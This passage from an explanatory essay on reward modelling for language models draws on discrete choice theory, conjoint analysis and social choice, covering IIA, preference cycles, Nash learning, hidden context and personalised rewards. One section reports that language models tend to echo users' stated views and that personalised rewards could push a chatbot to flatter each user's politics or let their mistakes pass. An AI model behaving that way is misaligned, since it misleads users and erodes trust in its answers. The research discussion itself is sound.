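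This is stronger evidence of influence than a shared equation, because the researchers named their source. Still, the logistic loss may not have reached language models only through search, since the 2017 paper had already credited Bradley and Terry for it, and Christiano and Amodei helped write both papers.

Tang and Feng describe their work as "among the first attempts" to systematically apply models of choice and ranking to language model alignment. Annotators can pick the best of several answers or rank the best few, and the method uses the result without splitting it into pairs.

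Parts of this had been done before. Ziegler and colleagues had used the multinomial logit for best-of-four choices six years earlier. Tang and Feng's loss for a single best answer uses the same formula, with the score from direct preference optimization in place of the reward model's. Rafailov and colleagues had also extended direct preference optimization to full rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining answer. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues had suggested considering that model for reward learning.

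Tang and Feng contribute a general method that can use many models of choice. One of the two they test, a Mallows model, starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more they differ from it. Unlike the logit, it uses only the order of the answers, not the size of the gaps between them. Their methods consistently beat the established ones on three open language models, and the Mallows version did especially well. The claim is reasonable if the emphasis is on "systematically", but language-model researchers had been using discrete choice theory since at least 2019, whether or not they called it that.

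Conjoint analysis is missing from Lambert and colleagues' history and from Stiennon and colleagues' references. Tang and Feng's introduction lists marketing among the fields that have studied choice models, along with psychology, economics and operations research, but it does not mention conjoint analysis either. The omission is understandable, since an AI researcher could learn the logit model from economics without coming across a conjoint study.

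## Can one score per answer describe how people choose?

A reward model gives each answer one number and predicts every choice from those numbers. By the end of the 1960s, economists and psychologists had found two reasons to doubt that one number per option could be enough. A person's choice between two options can depend on what else is available. Some people also seem to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

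### Red buses and blue buses

Suppose half the commuters in a town drive to work and half take a red bus. A second company then starts an identical service with blue buses. Nobody chooses a bus by its colour, so half the commuters should still drive and a quarter should take each bus. The logit model gives the car and the red bus the same score because they were equally popular, and it must give the blue bus that score too because it is identical to the red one. The model therefore predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, which means one driver in three will switch to a bus.

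The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, with an example about recordings of classical music. Economists usually use McFadden's version, which is about buses. The mistake comes from the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one after the blue bus is added.

### Decoys and compromises

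Psychologists call this the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. Marketing researchers later documented two other ways the list of options affects the choice.

A store sells a $600 laptop with an 8-hour battery and a $900 laptop with a 16-hour one. If it adds a third at $950 with a 15-hour battery, hardly anyone buys the new one, because the $900 laptop is cheaper and has a longer battery life. But the comparison makes the $900 laptop look like good value, so more people choose that one. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this attraction effect in 1982. If the third laptop instead costs $1,200 and runs for 24 hours, the $900 laptop becomes the middle option, and people tend to favour it more over the $600 one. Itamar Simonson described this compromise effect in 1989.

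The attraction effect is a deeper problem than the buses. In a random utility model, people pick the $900 laptop only if it has the highest utility for them. Adding an option to the list can't move the laptop from second place to first, so its share can't rise. Changing the noise in the model doesn't fix this, so the utilities themselves would have to depend on the list.

### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce preferences that run in a circle, using five gambles.

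| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the shaded part of a circle. Neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win, so Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize, taking A over B, B over C, and so on. The difference in chances between A and E was obvious, so he expected them to choose E over A.

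Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight whose first answers suggested this pattern. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Most of the eight behaved as predicted: they usually preferred each gamble to the next one down the table, but preferred E to A. Because of the screening, we can't tell from the experiment how common such preferences are. But in 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data with a more suitable test and found significant evidence of a cycle for only one of the eight.

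### Repairs to the logit

One of choice modellers' several answers to the bus problem was the nested logit, which McFadden and others developed in the 1970s. The analyst groups similar options and uses a number λ, between 0 and 1, for how much the options in a group differ. If all the scores are zero, the car has a weight of 1 and the group of two buses has a weight of 2^λ. When λ is 1, this is the ordinary logit and each option gets a third. As λ approaches 0, the group's weight approaches 1 and the car's share approaches its original 50%. When λ is 0.5, the car gets 41% and each bus gets 29%.

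The probit model returns to Thurstone's normal curves and includes the correlations that Case V leaves out. If a commuter who is unusually keen on the red bus one morning is just as keen on the blue one, the two buses compete with the car almost as a single option. But there are many correlations to estimate, as Thurstone had found, and no simple formula for the choice probabilities.

In 1972, Tversky proposed his own model, elimination by aspects. A person picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option remains. A commuter might start with "leaves whenever I like", which only the car offers, or with "no parking", which both buses offer. If the two features are equally likely to be picked, the car keeps its 50% and the buses share the rest.

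All three models can handle the buses. None can produce the attraction effect, since all three are random utility models.

A transport planner knows that two buses are alike, but a developer would need a way to work out which chatbot answers resemble each other. Tang and Feng list the nested logit and the probit among random utility models, but they tested neither. Their method could use any such model that developers can fit efficiently.

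### Dog, cat and feline

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applies the bus problem to language models. In its version, a chatbot guesses someone's favourite pet, and the possible answers are "dog", "cat" and "feline". The arithmetic is the same as for the buses, but near-copies are far more common among chatbot answers because there are so many ways to word the same thing.

In another of their examples, 60% of people prefer one kind of answer (say, detailed) and 40% prefer another (say, short). Annotators see two detailed answers and one short one, and pick the best. The people who like detail split their votes evenly, so the detailed answers get 30% each and the short one gets 40%. To match these shares, the logit has to score the short answer log(4/3), or 0.29, higher than each detailed one. The final stage of training then pushes the language model towards short answers, which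 most people like less. If the same people had compared one detailed answer with one short one, the detailed answer would have scored 0.41 higher.

Xu and colleagues derived a formula showing that, among lists containing both kinds of answer, one kind gets the higher score only if people choose it more often than its share of the places on the list. With pairs, that share is always half, so the kind that most people choose gets the higher score. In their simulations, the starting model produced the popular kind 80% of the time. In lists of four that contained both kinds, the popular kind would fill about 66% of the places on average, but people would choose it only 60% of the time, so it would get the lower score. A language model that is already good at producing popular answers makes this worse, because it fills the lists with near-copies that split the vote.

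The researchers also tested this on a real reward model, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied brief answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, choosing an informative answer about 70% of the time. When each training question had one answer of each kind, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each had one brief answer and three informative ones, its accuracy fell below 50%. The rule predicts this drop, since informative answers made up 75% of the options but were chosen only about 70% of the time. The set-up was artificial, though, with a single question and three deliberately similar answers.

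In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to pick the best of four continuations and fitted the same logit, so their reward models were open to this error. Whether it mattered depends on how similar the continuations were. InstructGPT's annotators ranked whole lists of answers, which the developers split into pairs. This avoids the problem in the example above, because people who like detail rank both detailed answers above the short one, so detailed answers win 60% of the mixed pairs (those with one detailed and one short answer). Comparing only each person's favourite with the other answers would not avoid it. A detailed favourite would produce one mixed pair and a short favourite would produce two, so short answers would win 57% of them.

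Some training methods go wrong even when people compare answers in pairs. Inclusive learning, which is meant to make a language model reflect the range of people's preferences, bases each wording's score on the model's probability of producing it. If 60% of people prefer one idea to another, each wording of the first should be 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. But if the first idea has 10 wordings and the second has 100, their total probabilities are in the ratio 15 to 100, and the model expresses the less popular idea 87% of the time. Long answers can vary in more ways than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect this method to favour long answers.

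### Two numbers instead of one

The other objection, that preferences can run in a circle, calls for a different kind of model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, proposed a general preference model that gives each answer a list of numbers. In the simplest case there are two, and the chance that A beats B is the logistic function of

s = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

where a₁ and a₂ are A's numbers and b₁ and b₂ are B's. If the second number is 1 for every answer, s is a₁ − b₁ and the model is Bradley–Terry. But suppose A has the numbers (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87). Then s is 0.87 for A against B, for B against C and for C against A, so each beats the next 70% of the time. The best that a single score can do here is to call all three equal. With enough numbers per answer, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

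A network that reads both answers together can also represent cycles, but it has to run once for every pair. Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 runs, whereas the general preference model needs 100. The output of a network that reads both answers may also depend on which one comes first. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on Zhang and colleagues' approach by separating the part of people's preferences that follows a ranking from the part that forms cycles.

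### Training towards a mixture

If preferences form a cycle, there is no best answer to train towards. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore changed the goal. They first train a network to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another. They then look for the language model π* that solves

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π beats π′)

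π* is the model whose lowest win rate against any rival is as high as possible. It is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two language models answer the same prompt and the preferred answer wins. The rules are the same for both players, so π* wins at least half the time against any rival.

For the cycle above, the solution is to give A, B and C a third of the time each. A rival that always gives A then wins 70% of the time against B, 30% against C and 50% against A, which averages 50%, and no other answer does better. A reward model, by contrast, would turn the slightest imbalance in the data into a preference for one answer. Munos and colleagues give an example in which a small change in the mix of annotators changes which answer the reward model ranks first but barely changes the Nash mixture.

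They also point out that the chatbot with the highest average score may not be the one whose answers people prefer most often, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one chatbot's answers score 10 30% of the time and 0 otherwise, while another's always score 2. The first has the higher average, 3 versus 2, but people prefer the second's answers 62% of the time. A developer has to decide whether to count how much better an answer is or only how often people prefer it.

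Researchers working on duelling bandits had used the same solution in 2015 for cases where no option beats all the others. They called it a von Neumann winner, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives both names. Munos and colleagues mention duelling bandits but do not cite the 2015 paper, and they base their argument on John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, so the link may be shared mathematics.

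Finding the mixture is harder than maximising a score, because a model that keeps adapting to beat its latest rival can itself cycle through the same strategies. Munos and colleagues had their model compete against a blend of its current and starting versions. They proved that, in a simplified setting, the model converges to the solution of a version of the game that penalises drifting from the starting model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives another algorithm for finding this solution.

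### What the alternatives gain

In tests published in 2025 by Zhang and colleagues, the general preference model predicted every choice correctly on four sets of cycles that they had constructed from an existing data set. A Bradley–Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. No ranking of three answers can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the most that a single score could achieve, though Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing.

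On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter language model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one, using the best of four list lengths. RewardBench only tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, so the improvement may come from extra flexibility rather than the ability to represent cycles.

The researchers then used both kinds of model to train chatbots. In all 12 comparisons, an AI judge gave a higher win rate to the chatbot trained with the general preference model. But AI judges tend to favour long answers, and when the scores were adjusted for length, that chatbot did worse in 10 of the 12. In one case its answers averaged 3,249 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 1,969 for the Bradley–Terry version.

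Length also complicates Tang and Feng's results for ranked choices. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred answers from a trained 8-billion-parameter model to answers from GPT-4 Turbo. SimPO is a variant of direct preference optimization that also uses the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Training method | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct preference optimization | 40.2% | 41.2% |
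| SimPO | 38.8% | 44.2% |
| Direct preference optimization, ranking split into pairs | 38.5% | 33.0% |
| Logit, top two of five answers | 47.7% | 40.1% |
| Mallows, top two of five answers | 53.0% | 42.0% |

The adjustment cuts the Mallows model's lead over direct preference optimization from 13 points to less than one, and SimPO comes first. It has less effect on the benefit of using a whole ranking instead of splitting it into pairs, where the logit version's lead falls from nine points to seven.

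A reward model, not people, ranked the answers in this experiment. Rankings that come from a single score contain no cycles or similarity effects. The gains must therefore come from how each method uses the rankings, not from describing more accurately how people choose.

There is less evidence for Nash learning. In Munos and colleagues' test on summaries of Reddit posts, an AI judge preferred the best Nash version to a standard RLHF model 59.8% of the time. The rate was 48.9% for a version that competed only against itself and 14.8% for one that competed only against the starting model. The researchers say they meant to show how the method works in practice, not that it is superior.

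### The case for one score

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) concerns choices among three or more answers, but annotators usually see only two. Xu and colleagues concede that the flaw is "not pronounced" when developers fit a reward model to pairs and then use it to train a language model. People's choices between pairs can still contradict the Bradley–Terry model, but checking this requires many comparisons of pairs from the same three answers, which training sets rarely contain.

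Comparing answers in pairs does not completely remove the similarity problem. In an example credited to the statistician Leonard Savage, a child can't decide between a pony and a bicycle. Adding a small accessory makes the bicycle plainly better, but the child still can't decide between it and the pony. Similarly, suppose annotators split evenly between two very different chatbot essays, and someone corrects a spelling mistake in the first. If 95% prefer the corrected version to the original, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 95% will also prefer it to the second essay. That is hard to believe, since spelling was probably not what divided them.

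Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, defend the single score on other grounds. A developer who generates 16 answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one only needs the scores to rank them correctly. Whether the reward model predicts that 60% or 90% of people would prefer the winner doesn't matter. The Bradley–Terry model can produce the correct ranking if each answer has a true score and annotators make fewer mistakes when those scores are further apart. Other methods can too. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, from one answer alone, whether it won or lost its comparison, and using the classifier's output as the score.

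This defence works better for picking the best of several answers than for reinforcement learning, where the gaps between scores also matter. Suppose three answers start out equally likely and score 0, 1 and 2. With the penalty β set to 1, the exact solution for the final stage of RLHF gives the best answer 67% of the time. Changing the scores to 0, 1 and 10 keeps the same order but raises that figure to more than 99.9%.

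The defence also assumes that true scores exist. Real cycles in people's preferences would seem to rule them out, but a few cycles in the data are weak evidence of real ones. If three answers are equally good and a judge decides each comparison by tossing a coin, the results will form a cycle a quarter of the time. Repeating the questions, as Tversky did, can separate real cycles from chance.

Cycles can also appear when each person has a consistent ranking but the rankings differ, as Munos and colleagues note. Comparisons of two answers may not reveal that the rankings differ. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report a result that such comparisons cannot identify the different types of annotator behind a data set, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers.

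## What is lost when many people are averaged into one score?

Developers usually fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons, without including who made each one. Market researchers also pooled their respondents' choices at first, but they largely stopped in the 1990s because an average can describe a buyer who doesn't exist. If half of all buyers would pay $400 extra for a lighter laptop and the other half would pay nothing extra, the average is $200. A company relying on that average would conclude that nobody would buy the lighter laptop for $300 more, although half of the buyers would.

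### Segments and individuals

A latent-class model assumes that a market contains a few segments, each with its own part-worths. It estimates the sizes and tastes of the segments from the choices alone, as DeSarbo, Ramaswamy and Cohen showed for choice-based conjoint analysis in 1995. Suppose two segments are equally large, and members of the first pick the lighter of two laptops 90% of the time, while members of the second pick it 20% of the time. Someone who picks the lighter one has an 82% chance of belonging to the first segment, and someone who picks it twice has a 95% chance.

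Fitting a separate model to each segment also reduces the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose half of commuters choose the red bus over the car 95% of the time, and the other half choose the car 95% of the time. When the blue bus is introduced, a logit model fitted to each half predicts that the car's total share will fall from 50% to 47%, whereas the pooled logit predicts 33%. The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) still holds within each half, but not across the whole market. Orme (1998), in *The Benefits of Accounting for Respondent Heterogeneity in Choice Modeling*, described IIA as much more of a problem for pooled models than for those that allow for differences between people.

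Mixed logit replaces the segments with a continuous range of tastes. The analyst assumes part-worths follow, say, a bell curve across the population, estimates the curve's centre and spread, and predicts a choice by averaging the logit formula over the curve.

Hierarchical Bayes uses the same two levels but also produces an estimate for each person. It combines the person's own answers with what is typical of everyone else, and gives more weight to whichever is more certain. Suppose one buyer's few answers suggest that a longer battery life is worth $400 to them, give or take $200. Across all buyers, the average is $200 and the spread is $100. The combined estimate for this buyer is $240. If more answers reduce the buyer's margin of error from $200 to $50, the estimate rises to $360.

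The population's typical values come from the same survey, so the program has to estimate them together with each person's values. It starts with a guess, draws new values for each person based on the population's values, then draws new values for the population based on the individuals' values, and repeats these two steps thousands of times. Sawtooth Software's *The CBC/HB System for Hierarchical Bayes Estimation* (2021) credits two landmark articles, one by Greg Allenby and James Ginter in 1995 and one by Peter Lenk and three colleagues, including Paul Green, in 1996. The first applications took up to two weeks on the most powerful computers available to academics, but most data sets now take ten minutes or less.

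Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996), in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, randomly deleted answers from a full conjoint survey and found that the method could still estimate each person's part-worths even when too few answers remained for ordinary regression. They also found that, on a fixed survey budget, it is better to ask more people fewer questions each if people differ a lot compared with the noise in their answers. InstructGPT's developers did roughly the opposite and had about 40 contractors produce all the rankings. That makes sense if the contractors are applying a common standard, but it is a poor way to find out how tastes vary among millions of users.

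### The better card on average

Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch (2005), in *Hierarchical Bayes Models*, use a real survey to show what pooling can hide. A regional bank that wanted to sell credit cards outside its home region asked 946 customers to choose between pairs of cards that differed in two attributes. Each customer saw 13 to 17 pairs. On the logit scale, coming from an out-of-state bank lowered a card's value to the average customer by 3.6 points. A low interest rate raised it by 4.8 points and a low annual fee by 4.0, so either would make up for the bank's location, and the low rate looked like the better offer.

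The low-fee card looks better when the bank uses the individual estimates. People who cared a lot about fees also tended to care less about where the bank was, so a low-fee card appealed strongly to some customers and not at all to others. If the bank targets people who value an offer at more than 10 points in total, the low-rate card reaches 4.5% of customers and the low-fee card reaches 7.5%. The cut-off of 10 is illustrative. The averaged and individual estimates also come from the same survey, and this comparison doesn't test either against the cards people later took.

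Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Flexibility without foresight*, compared models on data from real and hypothetical choices. Mixed logit and latent-class models, which allow preferences to differ between people, fitted the data better but were no better at predicting new choices or market shares, except when the forecast for a person used that person's earlier choices. This fits with Sawtooth Software's report that market simulations based on latent classes were usually more accurate than pooled ones if the simulations used what the model had learned about each respondent. Modelling these differences is therefore little help in predicting what a new chatbot user will choose, but it can help with returning users, who are the majority.

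### Sixty to forty

Suppose 60% of users rank three kinds of answer A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair and fits a single Bradley–Terry model.

| Pair | Actual result | Prediction of the pooled model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | A wins 60% | A wins 42% |
| A against C | A wins 60% | A wins 78% |
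| B against C | B wins 100% | B wins 82% |

Of three options, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C. Over 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 140 times. A fitted Bradley–Terry model has to match each option's total number of wins, so it gives B the highest score, 0.31 points above A, even though A beats B when the two are compared directly.

A would win if C were removed, even though C is nobody's favourite. A would also have the highest score if the developer showed each of the two pairs containing C less than half as often as the pair of A and B. The ranking therefore depends partly on how often the developer sampled each pair, which has nothing to do with what users want.

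B is a defensible choice, because everyone ranks it first or second and 40% of users rank A last. But a language model trained to maximise the score would give everybody B, including the majority who prefer A, and nobody could tell from the scores that users had disagreed.

### Hidden context

B wins under Borda count, a voting rule more than two centuries old, named after the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks below them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count if all pairs are equally common and the model can give each option any score.

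"Distributional Preference Learning" uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instruction the annotator was following. Its main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. If these users are 80% of the total and each lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10, mentioning it is worth 1.2 points per user on average. But it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

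Pooling does no harm of this kind if the differences between people act like random noise that is equally large for every answer, because the model then ranks answers by their average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can recover the average from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many there are. A comparison shows which answer a person prefers but not by how much. The data would therefore look the same if the low-income students gained 2 points instead of 10, but the average would then favour leaving the grant out.

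The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. In the 60–40 example, if slightly more than a third of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B would lose enough wins for A to come first. Paid annotators have little reason to try this, but users would have one if a chatbot learned from their feedback on political questions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. In one version it produces a mean μ and a spread σ, and the chance that people prefer A to B is

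P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given value. This is Thurstone's equation from 1927 with the correlation set to zero and the spreads left free. A wide spread suggests that people, or their instructions, disagree about the answer.

They tested the idea on Anthropic's data, in which annotators judged helpfulness in one half and harmlessness in the other. The hidden context was which of the two an annotator was judging. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

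| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Trained on both, range of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, not from outputting a range alone. Judging answers this way penalises those that one set of annotators liked and the other disliked. That caution is sensible when the disagreement is about harm, but applied to the Pell Grant, it could rank an answer low because some readers find it useless.

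### Overruling everybody

In social choice theory, economists and political theorists study how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They often set out conditions that a fair rule should meet and check which rules meet them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) did this for reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They argue that fitting a Bradley–Terry model makes sense if annotators are all making noisy guesses at the same truth, but not if their values legitimately differ.

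Ge and colleagues focus on two conditions. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule should output that ranking. In the 60–40 example that ranking is A, B, C, so the Bradley–Terry model fails this condition. Pareto optimality is much weaker, and requires only that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the rule should rank the preferred answer higher. The Borda count always meets this second condition. Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model can violate it when the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features, as in the simplest reward models.

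Their counterexample gives each answer two features, which we can call length and accuracy. A majority of annotators value both equally, while a minority want short answers and don't care about accuracy. The first answer has a length of 2 and an accuracy of 1, the second has 1 for both, and the third has 0 for both. The majority rank them from longest to shortest, and the minority rank them in reverse. Length alone can explain the pooled comparisons, so the best-fitting model rewards length and gives accuracy a weight of zero.

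Suppose each answer also has a near-copy, and the copy of the third is slightly shorter than the original and more accurate by a slightly larger amount. The majority prefer this copy because the gain in accuracy outweighs the lost length, and the minority prefer it because it is shorter. The model ranks it below the original, even though the training data include this unanimous comparison. The two answers are so similar that any reasonable weights give them almost the same score, so ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the training loss.

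Real reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum of two features, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that violations remain possible even with polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width. The proofs use worst cases with carefully placed answers, and nobody knows how common violations are in practice. Because many annotators rarely all agree, Hollender and Kraiczy treat the "voters" as written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, of which there may be only three or four. An answer that is better on every principle should get a higher score.

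Ge and colleagues meet both conditions with a different voting rule, based on how many rivals each answer beats by a majority. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. If the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, and the two answers in each comparison always differ by the same amount, a weighted-sum model satisfies Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions, though it can still go against majorities. Such a set of comparisons is close to the balanced designs used in conjoint analysis.

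### The Moral Machine

Conjoint analysis has been used directly in one branch of AI ethics. In 2016 researchers at MIT launched the Moral Machine, an online game in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the player decides who will die. Each session has 13 dilemmas with two possible outcomes. The game varies nine attributes, including the number of people at risk, their age and sex, whether they are human, whether they are crossing legally and whether the car has to swerve to save them. Edmond Awad and colleagues analyzed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories and reported the results in Nature in 2018.

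"The Moral Machine experiment" analysed people's decisions about whom a self-driving car should save, using the average marginal component effect, which political scientists had developed for conjoint surveys about election candidates. It measures how much changing one attribute changes the chance of being chosen, averaged over all the other attributes and all the respondents. The strongest effects were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Being young rather than old raised the chance of being saved by 49 percentage points. This worldwide average hides a much weaker preference for the young in a group of mostly Asian countries.

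Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, proved that an average effect can favour a feature that most respondents disfavour, even when every respondent is perfectly rational. They were writing about elections, but the argument also applies to moral dilemmas. Suppose every dilemma involves one young and one old pedestrian. In half the dilemmas, one of them is crossing illegally, and it is the young one as often as the old one. Among the players, 40% always save the young pedestrian. The other 60% save whoever is obeying the law, and save the older person if the law doesn't separate them. The young survive in 55% of the dilemmas, so the average effect favours them by 10 points, even though 60% of players would save the older person when age is the only difference.

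The minority have more influence because they always choose by age, while the majority use age only to break ties. The average therefore mixes how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it. Bansak and colleagues, who include the measure's inventors, accept this description and defend the mixture. They show that the measure is a generalised Borda count, and argue that strength matters in elections because a voter with a weak preference on one issue will vote on another. This is a good argument for using the measure to predict who wins an election. A carmaker that asks whom its cars should protect needs another reason to count strength, and so does a chatbot developer, whose pooled reward model follows the same rule.

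In a related 2018 project, Ritesh Noothigattu, Awad and colleagues fitted a separate random utility model to each of 1.3 million Moral Machine players before combining the models to decide new dilemmas. Ariel Procaccia, a member of that team, later worked with Ge on the axioms for reward models, so at least one person connects the conjoint study with the theory of RLHF.

### Scores with a place for the user

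If one score can't serve everyone, a reward model can take the user into account. The simplest way is to give each user a few weights:

r(user, answer) = w₁ × f₁(answer) + w₂ × f₂(answer) + … + w_k × f_k(answer)

Everyone shares the functions f, which might measure humour or rigour, and only the weights w are personal. This is matrix factorisation, except that a network calculates the answer's numbers from its text, so it can score an answer nobody has rated. A new user still has to make some choices before the model can estimate their weights. *LoRe*, a method that Avinandan Bose and colleagues published in 2025, takes this form and learns the shared functions from many users' comparisons.

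Sriyash Poddar and colleagues (2024) used a variational model, in which a second network reads a few of a user's past comparisons and produces a short list of numbers describing the user, each with a margin of uncertainty. The reward model takes these numbers as an extra input. Training pulls them towards a bell curve shared by all users unless the user's choices support different values. The population distribution plays the same role in hierarchical Bayes. Their tests on language models used simulated users.

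In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive several scoring rules from comparisons without needing to know who made each one. They took 550,000 comparisons, some by people and some by GPT models, and subtracted the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's in each. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction becomes a separate scoring rule, and a few comparisons from a new user determine how much weight each rule gets for that user.

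The table shows how often the usual single score and the best of the first 100 rules picked the better answer, with models of 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Test | 2B, single score | 2B, best rule | 8B, single score | 8B, best rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench, overall | 73.3% | 73.5% | 86.2% | 86.9% |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 71.9% | 89.9% |
| Humour and entertainment | 69.0% | 96.4% | 89.3% | 95.2% |
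| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 96.4% |

The gains are large on specialised qualities and close to zero overall. But the best rule was the one that scored highest on the test itself, and some categories had little more than 80 examples. If 100 rules all had a true accuracy of 70%, the best would score about 83% by chance on a test of that size. Chance can't plausibly explain the 29-point gain for user-friendliness, but it could explain the smaller gains. Luo and colleagues also fitted the weights from small sets of comparisons, as a real product would have to, and report that this beat both a single score and earlier ways of combining several scores.

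The directions describe how answers differ, not how people do. Length would probably emerge as a direction even if everyone had the same preference about it, since answers vary in length. The method provides a list of attributes, much as a conjoint analyst would, and differences between people appear only in the weights on those attributes. The test also uses categories in place of users, and a person who always picks the funnier answer is easier to learn from than one who wants jokes only on some days.

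*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a target profile, such as high fairness and moderate loyalty, instead of learning weights. A language model scores each possible answer on every attribute, and the system picks the answer closest to the target. Unlike a weighted sum, this can represent someone who wants a medium amount of detail. The system outperformed several other methods on two adapted data sets, one about moral questions and the other about the quality of chatbot answers. The profiles in those tests were given in advance, but real users would have to state their own. Marketers' self-explicated surveys had the same difficulty, because people can't reliably say how much each attribute matters to them.

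### Flattery and division

A personal reward model learns whatever explains a user's choices, which may include a preference for answers that agree with them. In a pooled model, such preferences partly cancel out. If half of users prefer answers that lean left and half prefer answers that lean right, the pooled score for political slant is about zero, and taking sides doesn't raise the chatbot's reward. With personal weights, the chatbot gets a higher reward by leaning left for one half and right for the other. In a 2024 article on the benefits and risks of personalised alignment, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues included polarisation among the risks and argued that society needs to decide the limits of acceptable personalisation.

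Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large language models tended to repeat back the views of users who had described themselves, even without a personal reward model. There is less evidence on whether personal rewards make this much worse among real users over months, and tests on simulated users can't answer that question.

Separate weights at least let a developer set limits. The developer could let users' choices determine the weights for humour, length and formality, but fix the weights for accuracy and harmlessness for everyone. However, the attributes are hard to separate cleanly. Someone who dislikes being corrected will pick answers that let their mistakes pass, and the model may misclassify this as a preference for a warmer tone.

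## Does the answer depend on how the question is asked?

A personal reward model rests on the assumption that each user has fairly stable weights for qualities such as humour and length, and that these weights can be inferred from their choices. Market researchers once assumed much the same about part-worths. In 1997 Joel Huber reviewed 20 years of conjoint research. He called the measurement of a true utility structure a "myth" and concluded that different kinds of survey give different part-worths for the same product.

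In one of Huber's examples, the weight respondents gave to price relative to brand doubled between the early and later tasks of a survey, so a brand worth an extra $100 to them at the start was worth only $50 by the end. Perhaps they got tired and fell back on price because it is the easiest attribute to compare. Or perhaps they had learned what was on offer and what they cared about, in which case the later answers are the better ones. The shift alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

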